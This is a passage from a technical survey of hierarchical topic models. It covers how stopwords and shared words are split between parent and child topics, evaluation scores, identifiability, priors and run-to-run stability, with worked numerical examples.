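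P(w) = λ₀ Σₖ θₖ βₖ(w) + λ₁ s(w) + λ₂ b(w),

where s is the document's special-word distribution and b is the background. The special words are for cases such as the name "Camejo", a minor candidate in the 2004 US presidential election. An ordinary topic model would treat an article about Camejo as one about elections and lose track of the name.

The prior on the switch gives each of the three sources the same weight, 0.3 imaginary words. But the background is a single distribution, while the first source is divided among 200 topics. The switch therefore strongly favors the background over any single topic. Before any data, the background's expected share of the document is a third, and each topic's is one six-hundredth.

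Chemudugunta and colleagues fitted the model to four collections. None of the ten-word lists they print for the background contains function words, which they had apparently removed. The background holds broad terms instead:

| Collection | Some of the top background words | Share of words from the background | Share of special words |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIPS papers | set, number, results, problem, function | 10% | 25% |
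| US patents | fig, end, extend, invent, claim | 5% | 58% |
| Associated Press news | nation, presid, polici, govern | 6% | 11% |
| Federal Register, a US government journal | tagnum, requir, section, determin | 11% | 50% |

(Some words are cut down to their stems, and "tagnum" looks like document markup.)

Once the model had seen a small part of a test document (20% of the words for NIPS and 10% for the patents), it predicted the rest much better than LDA did. It was also better at finding relevant documents for search queries. But Chemudugunta and colleagues also tested a version without the background, and its search results were not significantly different. The special words therefore accounted for most of the improvement in search. The background separated out broad terms but had little effect on search.

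### Frequent words that carry meaning

*Text Analysis for Science and Innovation Policy* (Wallach, 2010) describes an analyst's frustration in studying patents. All the topics consist of "the", "and" and "of", so the analyst deletes the stopwords. Then the topics all consist of "invention", "present" and "thereof", and the analyst needs another list made for patents. In machine-learning papers, meaningful words such as "model", "data" and "results" dominate the topics in the same way. Wallach and colleagues argue that with an asymmetric prior, a short standard list of articles, prepositions and conjunctions is enough, and the model can gather the other common words.

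A single shared topic does not distinguish these words from true stopwords, though. Fan and colleagues reserved one topic for common words and, in the other topics, gave low prior probability to words that occur throughout the collection. For the NIPS abstracts, the reserved topic's top words included "problem", "algorithms", "learning" and "data" alongside "from", "be" and "can". For the autism forums, it mixed "child", "autism" and "son" with "or", "it" and "you". "Child" might well be the best word for identifying a topic on a general medical forum, but it is too widespread in the autism posts to tell one from another.

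This method kept common words out of the other topics. Standard stopwords made up 5% of those topics' top words in the autism forums, 1% in the accident reports and none in the NIPS abstracts. An asymmetric prior on words can therefore work if it differs between topics. The version Wallach and colleagues rejected favoured the same words in every topic.

Fan and colleagues also asked ten people to mark uninformative words in topics from the autism forums. They marked 71% of the words when the model kept all stopwords, 26% when stopwords on a standard list had been removed beforehand, and 17% when the model kept all stopwords but used the reserved topic.

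### Scores that reward common words

Researchers often judge topics with automatic scores instead of asking people, and common words can distort those scores. A widely used one, coherence, checks whether a topic's most probable words occur in the same documents. For every pair of top words, with vᵢ the more probable of the two, it adds up

log [(D(vᵢ, vⱼ) + 1) / D(vᵢ)],

where D(vᵢ) is the number of documents containing vᵢ and D(vᵢ, vⱼ) is the number containing both. Scores are usually negative, and higher is better. Two words that appear in every document score about zero, close to the maximum, even if they have nothing to do with each other.

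In the autism forums, "the" occurs in 74% of posts, and "and" and "the" occur together in 58%. If "the" is the more probable word in the topic, the pair scores about log(0.58/0.74), or −0.24. "Autism" and "child" occur together in only 3% of posts. If "child" occurred in 15% of posts (an invented figure) and were more probable in the topic than "autism", that pair would score −1.6, although it is far more informative about the subject.

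The finished topics show the same problem. For the forums, the model that kept all stopwords had an average coherence of −45.5 over the top ten words, which is better than the −102.8 of another of Fan and colleagues' models, which also favoured medical terms from a public list. Yet stopwords made up 76% of the top 30 words in the first model and 9% in the second, while words that experts considered important made up 2% in the first and 20% in the second. The first model also scored better on pointwise mutual information, another measure based on words occurring together.

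As an alternative, Fan and colleagues propose lift, a word's probability in a topic divided by its probability in the whole collection. They average the logarithm of this ratio over each topic's top words. Lift ranked these two models the other way round, at 1.94 and 5.98. But a word that is common everywhere cannot have a high lift in any topic, so a root that had correctly gathered the shared vocabulary would score badly. Common words raise coherence and lower lift wherever they appear, so neither score shows whether a word belongs with a parent or a child.

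### What the tree adds

The tree structure itself favours the root as the place for words common to every document, even without a level prior that favours the top, because every document's path includes the root. Suppose a three-level tree has an even level prior, so that each level has an expected share of one third of every document. The root then has an expected third of the whole collection. A leaf has an expected third of only the documents whose paths end there, so if 25 leaves divide the documents equally, each has an expected one seventy-fifth of the collection.

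A flat model with unequal weights can gather stopwords much as a tree does. The two differ on words that only some documents share. Suppose that a tenth of a collection is about genetics, and that these papers take a quarter of their words from a general genetics topic with terms such as "gene". The flat prior is the same for every document, so at best it gives this topic an expected share of about 2.5% everywhere, including in chemistry papers. In a tree, the expected share can be 25% for papers whose path passes through the genetics node and zero for all others.

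In the patent models, a document's topic weights added up to about four imaginary words. With that total, a 2.5% share is a weight of 0.1, near the 0.08 at which copying was favored in the coatings example, and a 25% share is a weight of 1, near the 0.895 at which gathering was favored. So under the flat prior, separate topics for yeast and mouse genetics would tend to each keep a copy of "gene". The tree makes it easy for them to share the word one level up, without also sharing it with chemistry.

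The flat model's weights roughly indicate how general each topic is. In the patents, they fall from 0.895 for stopwords to 0.187 for "carbon" and "nanotubes" and about 0.05 for narrower subjects. But they do not show which narrow topics belong under which broad one.

Blei and colleagues found some evidence that the middle levels also help with prediction. On the *Journal of the ACM* abstracts, hierarchical LDA predicted unseen text better than flat LDA at every number of topics they tried around 140, although they expected flat LDA to do better with enough topics. They do not mention unequal topic weights for the flat model, so part of the tree's advantage may have come from the prior.

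## What stops a child topic from repeating its parent's words?

A topic tree lets papers on yeast and mouse genetics share the word "gene" through a parent topic. But hierarchical LDA draws each node's topic independently, so the yeast topic can also give "gene" a high probability. Topic modellers have handled this in two ways. In what we can call a residual design, a node holds the words that its ancestors do not already explain, so repetition is a fault. In an inheritance design, a child starts from its parent's word distribution and departs from it where the data support a change, so some repetition is normal.

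### Hofmann's cluster-abstraction model

*The Cluster-Abstraction Model* (Hofmann, 1999) described a residual design four years before hierarchical LDA. The model places a cluster of similar documents at each leaf of a tree. Each document belongs to one cluster, and each of its words comes from that cluster's leaf or a node above it. The probability of a word is the same weighted sum as in LDA, taken over the nodes on the document's path.

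Hofmann fitted the model by maximum likelihood, which looks for the settings that make the observed words most probable. Unlike the Bayesian models above, this method has no prior to distinguish between settings that fit equally well. The expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm alternates between estimating the probability that each node on the path produced each word occurrence and using those probabilities to recalculate every node's word distribution. Hofmann used an annealed version, which starts with more even probabilities and sharpens them gradually, to reduce the risk of settling on a poor solution.

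In Hofmann's trees, as in hierarchical LDA, many documents share the nodes near the root, so those nodes hold the general terms and the lower nodes can hold more specific ones. Hofmann removed stopwords beforehand, so the general terms are broad subject words, not "the" and "of".

He also compared this way of describing an inner node with a simpler one, which averages over the subtree and lists the most frequent words in all the documents below the node. That list includes words that are equally common in the rest of the collection. The cluster-abstraction model can assign such words to the node's ancestors, so the node's own list contains the words that distinguish its branch.

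### When the leaf explains everything

Hofmann noticed that this division of labour can break down. If all the documents in a cluster share the same level proportions, the model gives them all the same word distribution. The best such distribution matches the word frequencies of the whole cluster, and the leaf can match these by itself if its share is 100%. Maximum likelihood can therefore put all the weight on the leaves. The leaves then account for everything their parents could have explained, and the parents produce no words. This resembles feature absorption, in that the specific component carries the general content while the general component stays inactive.

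Suppose that the words in a yeast cluster are 40% "gene" and 60% "yeast". The model fits these frequencies perfectly if the parent produces 40% of the words, all "gene", and the leaf produces the other 60%, all "yeast". It fits them just as well if the leaf produces all the words, 40% "gene" and 60% "yeast".

The two arrangements fit the data differently if each document has its own proportions. Suppose one ten-word abstract contains "gene" twice and "yeast" eight times, and another contains them six and four times. A leaf that always mixes the words 40 to 60 fits neither abstract well. With "gene" at the parent and "yeast" at the leaf, the model can adjust the shares for each abstract, which makes the 20 words about 5.6 times as probable. Variation between documents therefore favors keeping general and specific words in separate topics.

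When a whole cluster shares the same proportions, Hofmann's remedy is to fit them on held-out words, which are not used to estimate the nodes' distributions. Suppose "chromosome" occurs in the held-out words of the yeast cluster but not in the words used to estimate the leaf. If the leaf has 100% of the weight, "chromosome" has a probability of zero, and so does the held-out text. The genetics node above the leaf was also estimated from papers on mice that contain "chromosome", so giving that node some weight makes the probability greater than zero.

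### Weights from held-out words

*Improving Text Classification by Shrinkage in a Hierarchy of Classes* (McCallum, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 1998) had already used held-out words in this way to sort documents into an existing hierarchy of categories. Word frequencies from a category with few documents are unreliable, so the paper mixed them with frequencies from the category's ancestors. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an uncertain estimate towards a more stable one.

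For a newsgroup about atheism, the estimated probability of "believe" is a weighted sum of four numbers: the word's frequency in that newsgroup, its frequency in the other religion newsgroups, its frequency in the newsgroups on all other subjects, and a probability that is the same for every word in the vocabulary. McCallum and colleagues subtracted each child's data from its parent's before calculating the parent's frequencies, so that no word counted twice along a path.

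The weights start equal, and a form of EM improves them. If the four sources give a held-out word probabilities of 0.004, 0.003, 0.0008 and 0.0002, they receive 50%, 37.5%, 10% and 2.5% of the credit for it. Each source's average credit over all held-out words becomes its new weight, and the procedure repeats, usually about a dozen times. To avoid permanently setting data aside, the researchers held out each document in turn and removed its words from the frequencies before using it to fit the weights.

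The table gives some of the weights they found for newsgroups, with two amounts of training data.

| Training documents | Newsgroup | Own words | Parent | Root | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 235 | talk.politics.guns | 37% | 9% | 2% | 52% |
| 235 | talk.politics.misc | 20% | 21% | 3% | 56% |
| 235 | talk.religion.misc | 10% | 26% | 3% | 61% |
| 7,497 | talk.politics.guns | 80% | 9% | 5% | 6% |
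| 7,497 | talk.politics.misc | 76% | 13% | 4% | 7% |
| 7,497 | talk.religion.misc | 66% | 23% | 5% | 6% |

The miscellaneous newsgroups rely more on their parents than the guns newsgroup does, which makes sense because they cover more general subjects. But the amount of data matters more. With 7,497 documents, a newsgroup's own words get at least 66% of the weight.

Accuracy gains followed the same pattern. On company web pages in 71 categories, shrinkage raised accuracy to 76%, from 66% for the best classifier without a hierarchy. In Yahoo's science directory, it raised accuracy from 29% to 37% for categories with 50 documents or fewer, but made no difference for those with more than 100.

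Held-out fitting therefore keeps the ancestors in use mainly when the leaves have little data. The same limit should apply to Hofmann's remedy. If a cluster contains enough text, its leaf learns the frequency of every word, including "chromosome", and giving that leaf a 100% share predicts held-out words as well as any other split.

Shrinkage also does not reduce repetition across the categories' word lists. The frequencies for talk.politics.guns include every word in that newsgroup except stopwords, however common the word is in other political newsgroups. The weights determine how much to trust each source, not which words belong to it. McCallum and colleagues mention that they were also studying how to use EM to redistribute individual words among the nodes on a path, which is what the cluster-abstraction model does.

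### Moving shared words up, or subtracting them

*Topic Models for Taxonomies* (Bakalov, McCallum and colleagues, 2012) fitted topics to 20,527 computer science abstracts already labeled from a subject hierarchy. One model, Labeled LDA, allowed each abstract to use only the topics for its own labels, which were all leaves of the hierarchy. Another also allowed it to use the topics for all the ancestors of those labels, so general words could be assigned to ancestor topics instead of leaf topics.

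Without the ancestor topics, the top ten words for the leaf "Database Applications" included "paper", "based", "information" and "system". With them, "paper" and "based" became the two most probable words at the root, and none of the four remained in the leaf's top ten. The model with ancestors also predicted unseen abstracts better.

However, the separation was only partial. "Data" remained among the top ten words at all four nodes from the root to "Database Applications". The word may be more frequent in database papers than the higher nodes can account for. If so, some repetition is useful even in a residual design.

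*On Horizontal and Vertical Separation in Hierarchical Text Classification* (Dehghani, Azarbonyad and colleagues, 2016) removes shared words more directly. The data are speeches from the Dutch parliament, with stopwords kept, arranged in a hierarchy of parliament, government or opposition, party, and individual member. The method starts with the word frequencies of each node. Moving down the tree, it removes from each node what its ancestors explain. Then, moving up, it removes words that are characteristic of only one descendant, so that a party's list is not filled with the favourite words of one talkative member.

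To remove an ancestor's words, the method treats a node's word frequencies as a mixture of the ancestor's distribution and an unknown distribution specific to the node, which it estimates with EM. The researcher sets the ancestor's share of the mixture in advance, and different shares can give very different specific distributions for the same speeches. Suppose a party's words are half "the" and half "tax", while parliament's are half "the", a quarter "tax" and a quarter "school". If parliament accounts for half of the party's words, the party's specific distribution is still 37.5% "the". If parliament accounts for 90%, only "tax" remains.

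### Children drawn around their parents

*Learning a Concept Hierarchy from Multi-labeled Documents* (Nguyen, Boyd-Graber and colleagues, 2014) uses an inheritance design to arrange the subject labels of bills in the US Congress into a tree. The model draws each child's topic from a Dirichlet distribution centred on the parent's topic. The researchers reason that if people talk about "pedagogy" in education, they probably also talk about it in university education.

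In terms of imaginary counts, the parent gives the child β words, divided up according to the parent's own distribution. If the child has M real words, m of them occurrences of w, and we ignore any nodes below it, the expected probability of w is

(m + β × parent's probability of w) / (M + β).

Suppose β is 1,000 and the parent gives "pedagogy" a probability of 1%. A child with 500 words, none of them "pedagogy", still gives it a probability of about 0.67%. With 50,000 words and still no "pedagogy", the probability falls to about 0.02%. So a child largely copies its parent until it has enough data to drop the words it doesn't use.

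Child topics also influence their parents, because the algorithm of Nguyen and colleagues adds counts from the children when it updates a parent's topic. In the tree for the 112th Congress, "United Nations" is a top term for international affairs and appears again in three topics below it, on foreign aid, religion and the Middle East. Real usage may explain the repetition as well as the prior does, since bills on all these subjects can mention the United Nations.

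Inheritance also makes level assignments less certain. In this model, a bill can draw words from its labels' topics and from all their ancestors. If the child gives "United Nations" nearly the same probability as the parent does, its assignment to one or the other depends mostly on how much the bill uses each topic.

*Summarizing topical content with word frequency and exclusivity* (Bischof and Airoldi, 2012) also centres each child on its parent, but lets the strength of inheritance differ from word to word. Its model, Hierarchical Poisson Convolution, draws the logarithm of the rate at which a child uses a word from a normal distribution centred on the logarithm of the parent's rate. The model learns a separate variance for each word and each parent. If a parent uses a word once per thousand words, a standard deviation of 0.1 would put about two thirds of its children between 0.90 and 1.11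 uses per thousand. With a standard deviation of 1, the range would be 0.37 to 2.7.

Bischof and Airoldi fitted the model to 806,791 Reuters news stories that staff had sorted into 102 hierarchical categories. They removed the labels that Reuters had automatically added for all the categories above a story's own. A story labelled only "metals trading" therefore takes all its words from that topic, including words such as "said" and "market" that a residual design could assign to a higher node.

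### What a reader sees at a node

A node's most probable words mean different things under the two designs. This invented example follows one path through a tree of scientific abstracts.

| Node | Top words, residual design | Top words, inheritance design |
|---|---|---|
| Root | the, of, results | the, of, results |
| Genetics | gene, DNA, mutation | the, of, gene |
| Yeast | yeast, budding, strain | the, of, yeast |

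Residual lists quickly show what is special about each node. But the yeast list omits "gene" even though yeast papers use it constantly, so a reader has to combine the lists along the whole path to see what a yeast paper contains. An inheritance list describes the node's documents by itself, but words common to the whole tree can hide the informative ones.

Bischof and Airoldi therefore changed how they rank the words instead of changing the topics. They define a word's exclusivity as its rate in one topic divided by its total rate in that topic and its siblings. Lift is similar, but compares a word's rate in the topic with its rate in the whole collection. They rank all the words by frequency and by exclusivity, scale both ranks to between 0 and 1, and take the harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. A word at 0.99 for frequency but 0.30 for exclusivity scores 0.46, while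 a word at 0.90 for both scores 0.90.

The top words for metals trading are "said", "gold", "price", "copper" and "market" when ranked by frequency alone, and "copper", "aluminium", "metal", "gold" and "zinc" when ranked by the combined score. "Price" and "market" drop out because the other commodity topics use them too. They are still probable words in the metals topic, so the second list resembles a residual added to a distribution inherited from the parent. Rare words rarely reach the top because there is little evidence about them, so the model keeps their rates close to the parent's.

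### How much parents and children overlap

Researchers now often measure repetition by comparing the top words of parent and child topics. Eshima and Mochihashi (2023), in *Scale-Invariant Infinite Hierarchical Topic Model*, did this for models of both designs on 2,225 BBC news articles. An average of 3% of top words were repeated between parents and children in hierarchical LDA (the nested Chinese restaurant process model), compared with 28% in their own model, which draws each child around its parent.

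Hierarchical LDA had less overlap between parent and child topics, but that does not make its tree better. It produced 517 topics for these articles, compared with 38 for the new model, and many of its topics repeated one another even though they differed from their parents. For example, several neighbouring topics about film had "film", "star" or "actor" among their top words. Eshima and Mochihashi caution that parents and children need some words in common to make sense together. However, when they asked crowdworkers to match child topics to their parents, hierarchical LDA performed competitively despite its low overlap.

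In *On the Affinity, Rationality, and Diversity of Hierarchical Topic Modeling*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) treat repetition as a defect and attribute it to the structure of earlier neural topic models. In some of these models, every higher topic is a weighted mixture of the lowest topics. The parent is then an average of its descendants, much like the subtree averages in Hofmann's comparison, and is no more general than they are.

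TraCo uses a residual design that works in both directions. Each level reconstructs the document separately, but the model supplies the top words of the levels directly above and below it, so the level gains less from covering those words again.

Wu and colleagues used a diversity score to measure how much parents' and children's top words differ, with 1 meaning no repetition. Removing this whole scheme, both the separate reconstruction and the supplied words, lowered the score on all five of their text collections, for example from 0.958 to 0.772 on papers from the NeurIPS machine-learning conference. It also lowered a separate score for how closely parents and children are related, so in this model the scheme reduced repetition without making children less related to their parents.

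The newest measurements suggest that models can also avoid repetition too much. In *Label Semantic Expansion via Label Guided Neural Topic Modeling*, Zheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared TraCo and another neural model, NGHTM, with their own model, LGNTM, which ties each topic to a label in a given hierarchy. They tested the models on summaries of US congressional bills and abstracts from Web of Science, a database of research papers. Their relatedness score compares the meanings of parents' and children's top words and penalises duplicates.

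| Model | Diversity, bills | Relatedness, bills | Diversity, abstracts | Relatedness, abstracts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NGHTM | 0.990 | 0.214 | 0.992 | 0.257 |
| TraCo | 0.987 | 0.204 | 0.995 | 0.211 |
| LGNTM | 0.902 | 0.321 | 0.907 | 0.327 |

The older models repeat almost no words here, but their parent and child topics are less closely related. LGNTM repeats more and scores higher on relatedness, even with the penalty for duplicates, but it has the advantage of learning from the correct labels. The diversity scores depend heavily on the collection and the number of topics. NGHTM scored 0.905 on the NeurIPS papers in Wu and colleagues' tests and about 0.99 in both of these tests.

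Other recent work does not measure repetition between parents and children separately. *CobwebTM* (2026) assesses its trees by how well the words of parents and children go together and by how much siblings differ. *A Multifacet Hierarchical Sentiment-Topic Model with Application to Multi-Brand Online Review Analysis* (2025) uses an affinity score that is higher when parents are consistent in meaning with their own children. Keeping a parent's words in its children can therefore raise a model's score on one of these measures while lowering its score on Wu and colleagues' diversity measure.

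## When do the data leave the split between parent and child open?

Diversity and relatedness scores compare finished trees but do not show whether the documents supported one division of the words over another. Two trees can divide the shared vocabulary differently and still give every document the same probability, as in Hofmann's case where the leaves account for all the words. The range of divisions that fit the documents equally well depends mainly on how much the level proportions vary from one document to the next.

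### When every document has the same proportions

An invented collection of documents has a vocabulary of four words and a tree with a root and two leaves, one for sport and one for politics. In the sport documents, "the", "model", "ball" and "vote" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 0. In the politics documents, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0 and 0.4. Every document takes the same share of its words from the root.

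The probability of the collection then depends only on these two overall distributions, so any root and leaves that add up to them fit the data equally well.

If the root has a share λ and gives the word w a probability of r(w), it contributes λr(w) to the word's probability in both kinds of document. This contribution cannot exceed the word's probability in either of them:

λ r(w) ≤ min(p_sport(w), p_politics(w)).

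The smaller probability is 0.5 for "the", 0.1 for "model" and zero for the other two words. These add up to 0.6, so the root can supply anywhere from 0% to 60% of every document.

| | As much as possible at the root | Nothing at the root |
|---|---|---|
| Root's share of each document | 60% | 0% |
| Root topic | the 0.83, model 0.17 | unused |
| Sport leaf | model 0.25, ball 0.75 | the 0.5, model 0.2, ball 0.3 |
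| Politics leaf | vote 1 | the 0.5, model 0.1, vote 0.4 |

Many arrangements between the table's two columns fit the documents just as well. The documents do rule some out. "Ball" and "vote" cannot be at the root, and because "model" is twice as common in sport documents as in politics documents, at least half of its occurrences in sport documents must come from the sport leaf. More documents of the same kind would make the estimates of the two overall distributions more precise, but would not help us choose between the columns.

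Knowing the root's share would determine the split only if that share were 60%. At 50%, for example, the root can consist of "the" alone, and both leaves then keep a copy of "model". The root can also be 80% "the" and 20% "model", and then the politics leaf loses "model" but both leaves keep some "the".

A third leaf can rule out some splits. If the collection also had cooking documents that never used "model", the root could not hold the word, because the root contributes to every path. Sport and politics could then share "model" only through an extra node above both.

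### When the proportions vary

Now suppose that documents differ in how much they take from the root. A sport document with a root share of t has the word distribution

t r + (1 − t) c,

where r is the root topic and c is the sport leaf's topic. As t changes, this distribution moves along a straight line between c and r. The politics documents lie on another line, which also passes through r. If the documents are long, their word frequencies show where both lines run. Two different lines can cross at only one point, so the documents determine the root topic.

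The data do not necessarily determine the leaf. Suppose the root topic is 80% "the" and 20% "model", the sport leaf contains only "ball", and the root shares of the sport documents range from 40% to 70%. The document closest to the leaf has a root share of 40%, so its distribution is 32% "the", 8% "model" and 60% "ball". A leaf with this distribution could produce that document by itself, and every other sport document is a mixture of this new leaf and the root.

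| Document's distribution (the, model, ball) | Root share if the leaf is (0, 0, 1) | Root share if the leaf is (0.32, 0.08, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32, 0.08, 0.60 | 40% | 0% |
| 0.44, 0.11, 0.45 | 55% | 25% |
| 0.56, 0.14, 0.30 | 70% | 50% |

In general, if the leaf absorbs a share s of the root topic, a document whose root share was t needs a new root share of

t′ = (t − s) / (1 − s).

This works as long as t′ is not negative for any document, so s can be as large as the smallest root share among the documents on that path. Nearly every English text contains many stopwords, so if the stopwords are at the root, even the smallest root share is large, and the leaf can absorb many of the root's words without any loss of fit.

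### What would settle the leaf

Flat topic models have the same problem. *Learning Topic Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2021) describes topics as the corners of a geometric shape that must enclose all the documents, and without further constraints many shapes can do so.

The corners would be fixed if every topic had an anchor word, which no other topic uses. In the sport example, if "the" occurred only in the root topic, the leaf would have to be "ball" alone. The corners would also be fixed if every topic had at least one document that used only that topic. A sport document with no root words would fix the leaf, but if stopwords are at the root, that document could not contain any stopwords. Chen, He and colleagues point out that real topics are often correlated and share keywords, which breaks such conditions.

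Chakraborty, Lei and Nguyen (2024), in *Learning Topic Hierarchies by Tree-Directed Latent Variable Models*, study a model that resembles hierarchical LDA with a finite tree. They prove that, under certain conditions, sufficiently long documents determine the topics and how the paths share them. They say they know of no earlier work on whether a topic hierarchy is identifiable, meaning that different hierarchies produce different data.

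Some of the conditions exclude special cases. No topic may be a mixture of other topics on its path, and two paths of the same dimension may not lie in the same flat space (in the two-leaf example, the sport and politics documents may not lie on the same line). The most important condition here is that the distribution of level proportions must give some probability to every possible mixture, including those with almost no root words. The sport documents don't meet this condition because they all have a root share of at least 40%. If some had a share close to zero, we could use them to locate the leaf.

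Even under these conditions, the data do not always determine which topic is the parent and which is the child. If a node has only one child, the two topics occur on the same paths, and swapping them changes nothing. Chakraborty and colleagues encountered this when they fitted a four-level tree to 641 *New York Times* articles about hockey, soccer, the Middle East and the Americas. Each node on the second-lowest level had one child, so the order of the bottom two levels was arbitrary.

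The same tree had a general sports topic above separate branches for hockey and soccer. "Goal", "game" and "score" were among the top words in both branches, and Chakraborty and colleagues remark that the sports topic should ideally have given these words more probability. The kind of ambiguity in the sport example could explain this. The sampler may also have missed a better solution, or the two sports may use these words at different rates. Chakraborty and colleagues don't test these explanations.

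### How priors break ties

When two trees fit the data equally well, a Bayesian model assigns higher posterior probability to the one whose level proportions are more probable under its prior. The difference can be large even when the prior looks neutral.

Suppose the prior on the root share is uniform between 0 and 100%. If the sport leaf is "ball" alone, the prior spreads its probability over the whole line from "ball" to the root topic, including the 40% nearest to "ball", where there are no documents. If the leaf has absorbed shared words, the line is only 60% as long, so the probability is 1/0.6, or about 1.67, times as dense where the documents are. Each long sport document becomes about 1.67 times as probable, and ten of them together about 165 times as probable. A uniform prior therefore favours the leaf that has absorbed as much of the root topic as possible.

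Chen, He and colleagues found this effect in flat models. They average over all topic mixtures with a uniform distribution and choose the topics that make the documents most probable. This procedure favours the smallest shape that encloses the documents, although it never calculates a volume. This helps in their work because it selects one solution out of many. In the sport example, it selects the leaf with more shared vocabulary.

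The level prior for the *Journal of the ACM* tree keeps root shares close to 50%. The leaf that contains only "ball" implies root shares from 40% to 70%. The leaf that has absorbed the most implies shares from 0 to 50%, and this prior makes the lower part of that range extremely improbable. If the sport documents are spread evenly over their range, the leaf that this prior favours most has absorbed about 8% of the root topic, compared with 40% under the uniform prior.

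Blei and colleagues write that a larger π, which keeps level proportions closer to their expected values, enforces the notions of generality and specificity and makes the trees more interpretable. In cases like this one, the clean separation between root and leaf would come from the prior.

The prior on topics also has an effect, since a small η favours the leaf with only "ball". But this prior applies once per topic, while the level prior applies to every document. In a large collection, the level prior will usually outweigh the topic prior when they favour different arrangements that fit the data equally well.

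The two priors can also combine to duplicate a broad term. In the example with fixed proportions, suppose the level prior holds the root's share at 50% and the topic prior favours as few words per topic as possible. The best arrangement then puts "the" alone at the root and "model" in both leaves.

*Learning Topic Models and Latent Bayesian Networks Under Expansion Constraints* (2012) chooses topics by sparsity. It gives conditions on how the topics' vocabularies overlap under which the true topics are the sparsest vectors that can be formed by combining topics. For the sport documents, this criterion selects the leaf that contains only "ball", because it has one word instead of three. If the documents had come from a leaf that included "the" and "model", the criterion would remove those words and give the wrong leaf, so the guarantee depends on conditions that exclude such cases.

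Knowing the distribution of the topic proportions can also settle the split between parent and child. *Convergence Rates of Latent Topic Models Under Relaxed Identifiability Conditions* (2017) shows that three words per document are enough for a technical form of identifiability in flat models, if no topic is a weighted sum of the others. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, it assumes that this distribution is known. If we knew that the root shares of the sport documents ran from 40% to 70%, we could reject the leaf that implies shares from 0% to 50%. But if we assumed the wrong shares, we could reject the right leaf.

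### A near-tie for one word

Even when the topics are settled, it can remain unclear which node produced a particular word. Suppose that a document takes 60% of its words from the root, 30% from the middle level and 10% from the leaf, and that the algorithm is assigning a level to one occurrence of "model". The vocabulary has 1,500 terms, and η, the imaginary count for each term at each node, is 1. Multiplying each share by the word's smoothed frequency at that node gives these results:

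| Level | Other occurrences of "model" | All words at the node | Share × smoothed frequency | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 500 | 40,000 | 0.6 × 501/41,500 = 0.00724 | 51% |
| Middle | 80 | 2,000 | 0.3 × 81/3,500 = 0.00694 | 49% |
| Leaf | 0 | 300 | 0.1 × 1/1,800 = 0.00006 | under 1% |

"Model" is more than three times as frequent at the middle node as at the root (4% against 1.25% before smoothing). The document's larger root share offsets part of this difference. Smoothing offsets the rest, because adding 1,500 imaginary words lowers the frequency of "model" much more at a node of 2,000 words than at one of 40,000.

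Changing the smoothing value η can therefore change which level is more probable. With η at 0.1, the root's chance falls to 40% and the middle node's rises to 60%. With η at 2, the root's chance is 58%.

Ten times as much text with the same word frequencies would have the same effect as lowering η to 0.1. With unlimited text, smoothing would no longer matter, and the probabilities would settle at about 38% for the root and 62% for the middle node. No amount of text would bring either probability close to 100%, because both nodes would still be plausible sources of the word.

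One benefit of this uncertainty is that the rest of the document can influence the choice. In a document with shares of 50%, 40% and 10%, the same "model" would have a 39% chance of coming from the root when η is 1. Yoshida, Hisano and Ohnishi (2020), in *Gaussian Hierarchical Latent Dirichlet Allocation*, argue that LDA can assign "bank" to different topics in different contexts because a word factor and a document factor are balanced. They argue that in a related model that represents words as points in space, the word factor outweighs the document factor, and a word tends to get stuck in one topic.

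### Tests on simulated documents

Nobody knows the correct tree for real text, but researchers can generate documents from a known tree and check whether the algorithm recovers it. Blei and colleagues did this with ten simulated collections, each with 100 documents of 250 words and a vocabulary of 100 terms. The algorithm recovered the correct tree in all but two cases. In one, it put a single document path in the wrong place. In the other, the tree it found had a higher posterior probability than the true one, so a better search would not have corrected the error. Blei and colleagues attribute this error to the limited amount of data.

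They warn that the topics in this test were sparse and probably very different from one another, and that trees are harder to identify when topics are similar or words have several meanings. With their setting of η = 0.005, two draws from the same topic give the same word about 67% of the time on average, so most of these topics consist almost entirely of one or two words.

In their 2003 experiments, Blei and colleagues used less extreme topics, with η = 0.1, for which the corresponding figure is 10%. They generated 50 collections from each of five tree shapes, with 100 documents of 1,000 words per collection. The algorithm found the exact shape in half of the 250 collections, with rates from 30% to 70% depending on the tree, and was never wrong by more than three nodes. It made more mistakes than in the later test, even though the documents were four times as long. The two tests also used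 different trees, so the similarity of the topics may not be the only reason.

Both tests mainly check the shape of the tree and the paths of the documents. They are also easier than real text because the researchers generated the documents from the kind of model they then fit. With real text, nobody knows whether the model's assumptions about level proportions are correct.

Simulations also show that an algorithm can get the split wrong even when the data are unambiguous. Chakraborty and colleagues gave their algorithm the correct shape of a seven-topic tree and had it find the topics. In one run, it found a topic close to each of the true ones but put the root topic in a leaf, and the arrangement had not improved after 10,000 iterations. When they ran eight samplers in parallel and kept the one with the highest likelihood, they recovered the correct arrangement every time.

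Another experiment compared eight candidate trees by how well they predicted unseen documents. The true tree, which had five topics, did better than the other five-topic trees. But three larger trees that contained the true one predicted almost equally well, with at least one path that very few documents used. A tree could therefore predict well despite having unnecessary nodes.

### Stability across runs

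If several trees are about equally probable given the data and the prior, repeated runs on the same documents should produce different trees. Miller and McCoy (2017), in *Topic Model Stability for Hierarchical Summarization*, measured how much runs differ. They wanted to use topic trees to organise summaries of long texts, but repeated analyses of the same articles about global warming seemed to give different trees.

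After removing stopwords, they used a simplified version of the nested HDP of Paisley and colleagues, in which a document can use several branches. For each setting, they ran the model four times, matched similar topics across the runs and built an average tree. The table shows the proportion of topics they could match to this tree at their medium setting for the number of topics.

| Collection | Flat model | Two levels below the root | Three levels below the root |
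|---|---|---|---|
| *Journal of the ACM* abstracts | 100% | 85% | 57% |
| Global warming articles | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| PNAS abstracts | 99% | 87% | 69% |

Miller and McCoy conclude that flat models and trees with two levels below the root are stable enough for their purpose, but that trees with three levels are not. Part of this drop in stability comes from their method, which matches two topics only if all the nodes above them also match. One mismatch near the top therefore excludes the whole branch below it. The trees with three levels also scored lower on similarity, partly because that score counts unmatched topics as zero.

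Miller and McCoy also ran the model 16 times on papers from the NIPS conference, with somewhat different settings between runs, each time producing a tree with three levels below the root. All 16 trees formed one group under a lenient standard of similarity. A stricter standard produced three groups, of five, three and two trees, and left six trees ungrouped. They suggest that separate groups might correspond to different but reasonable ways of organising the same subject, as different people might produce.

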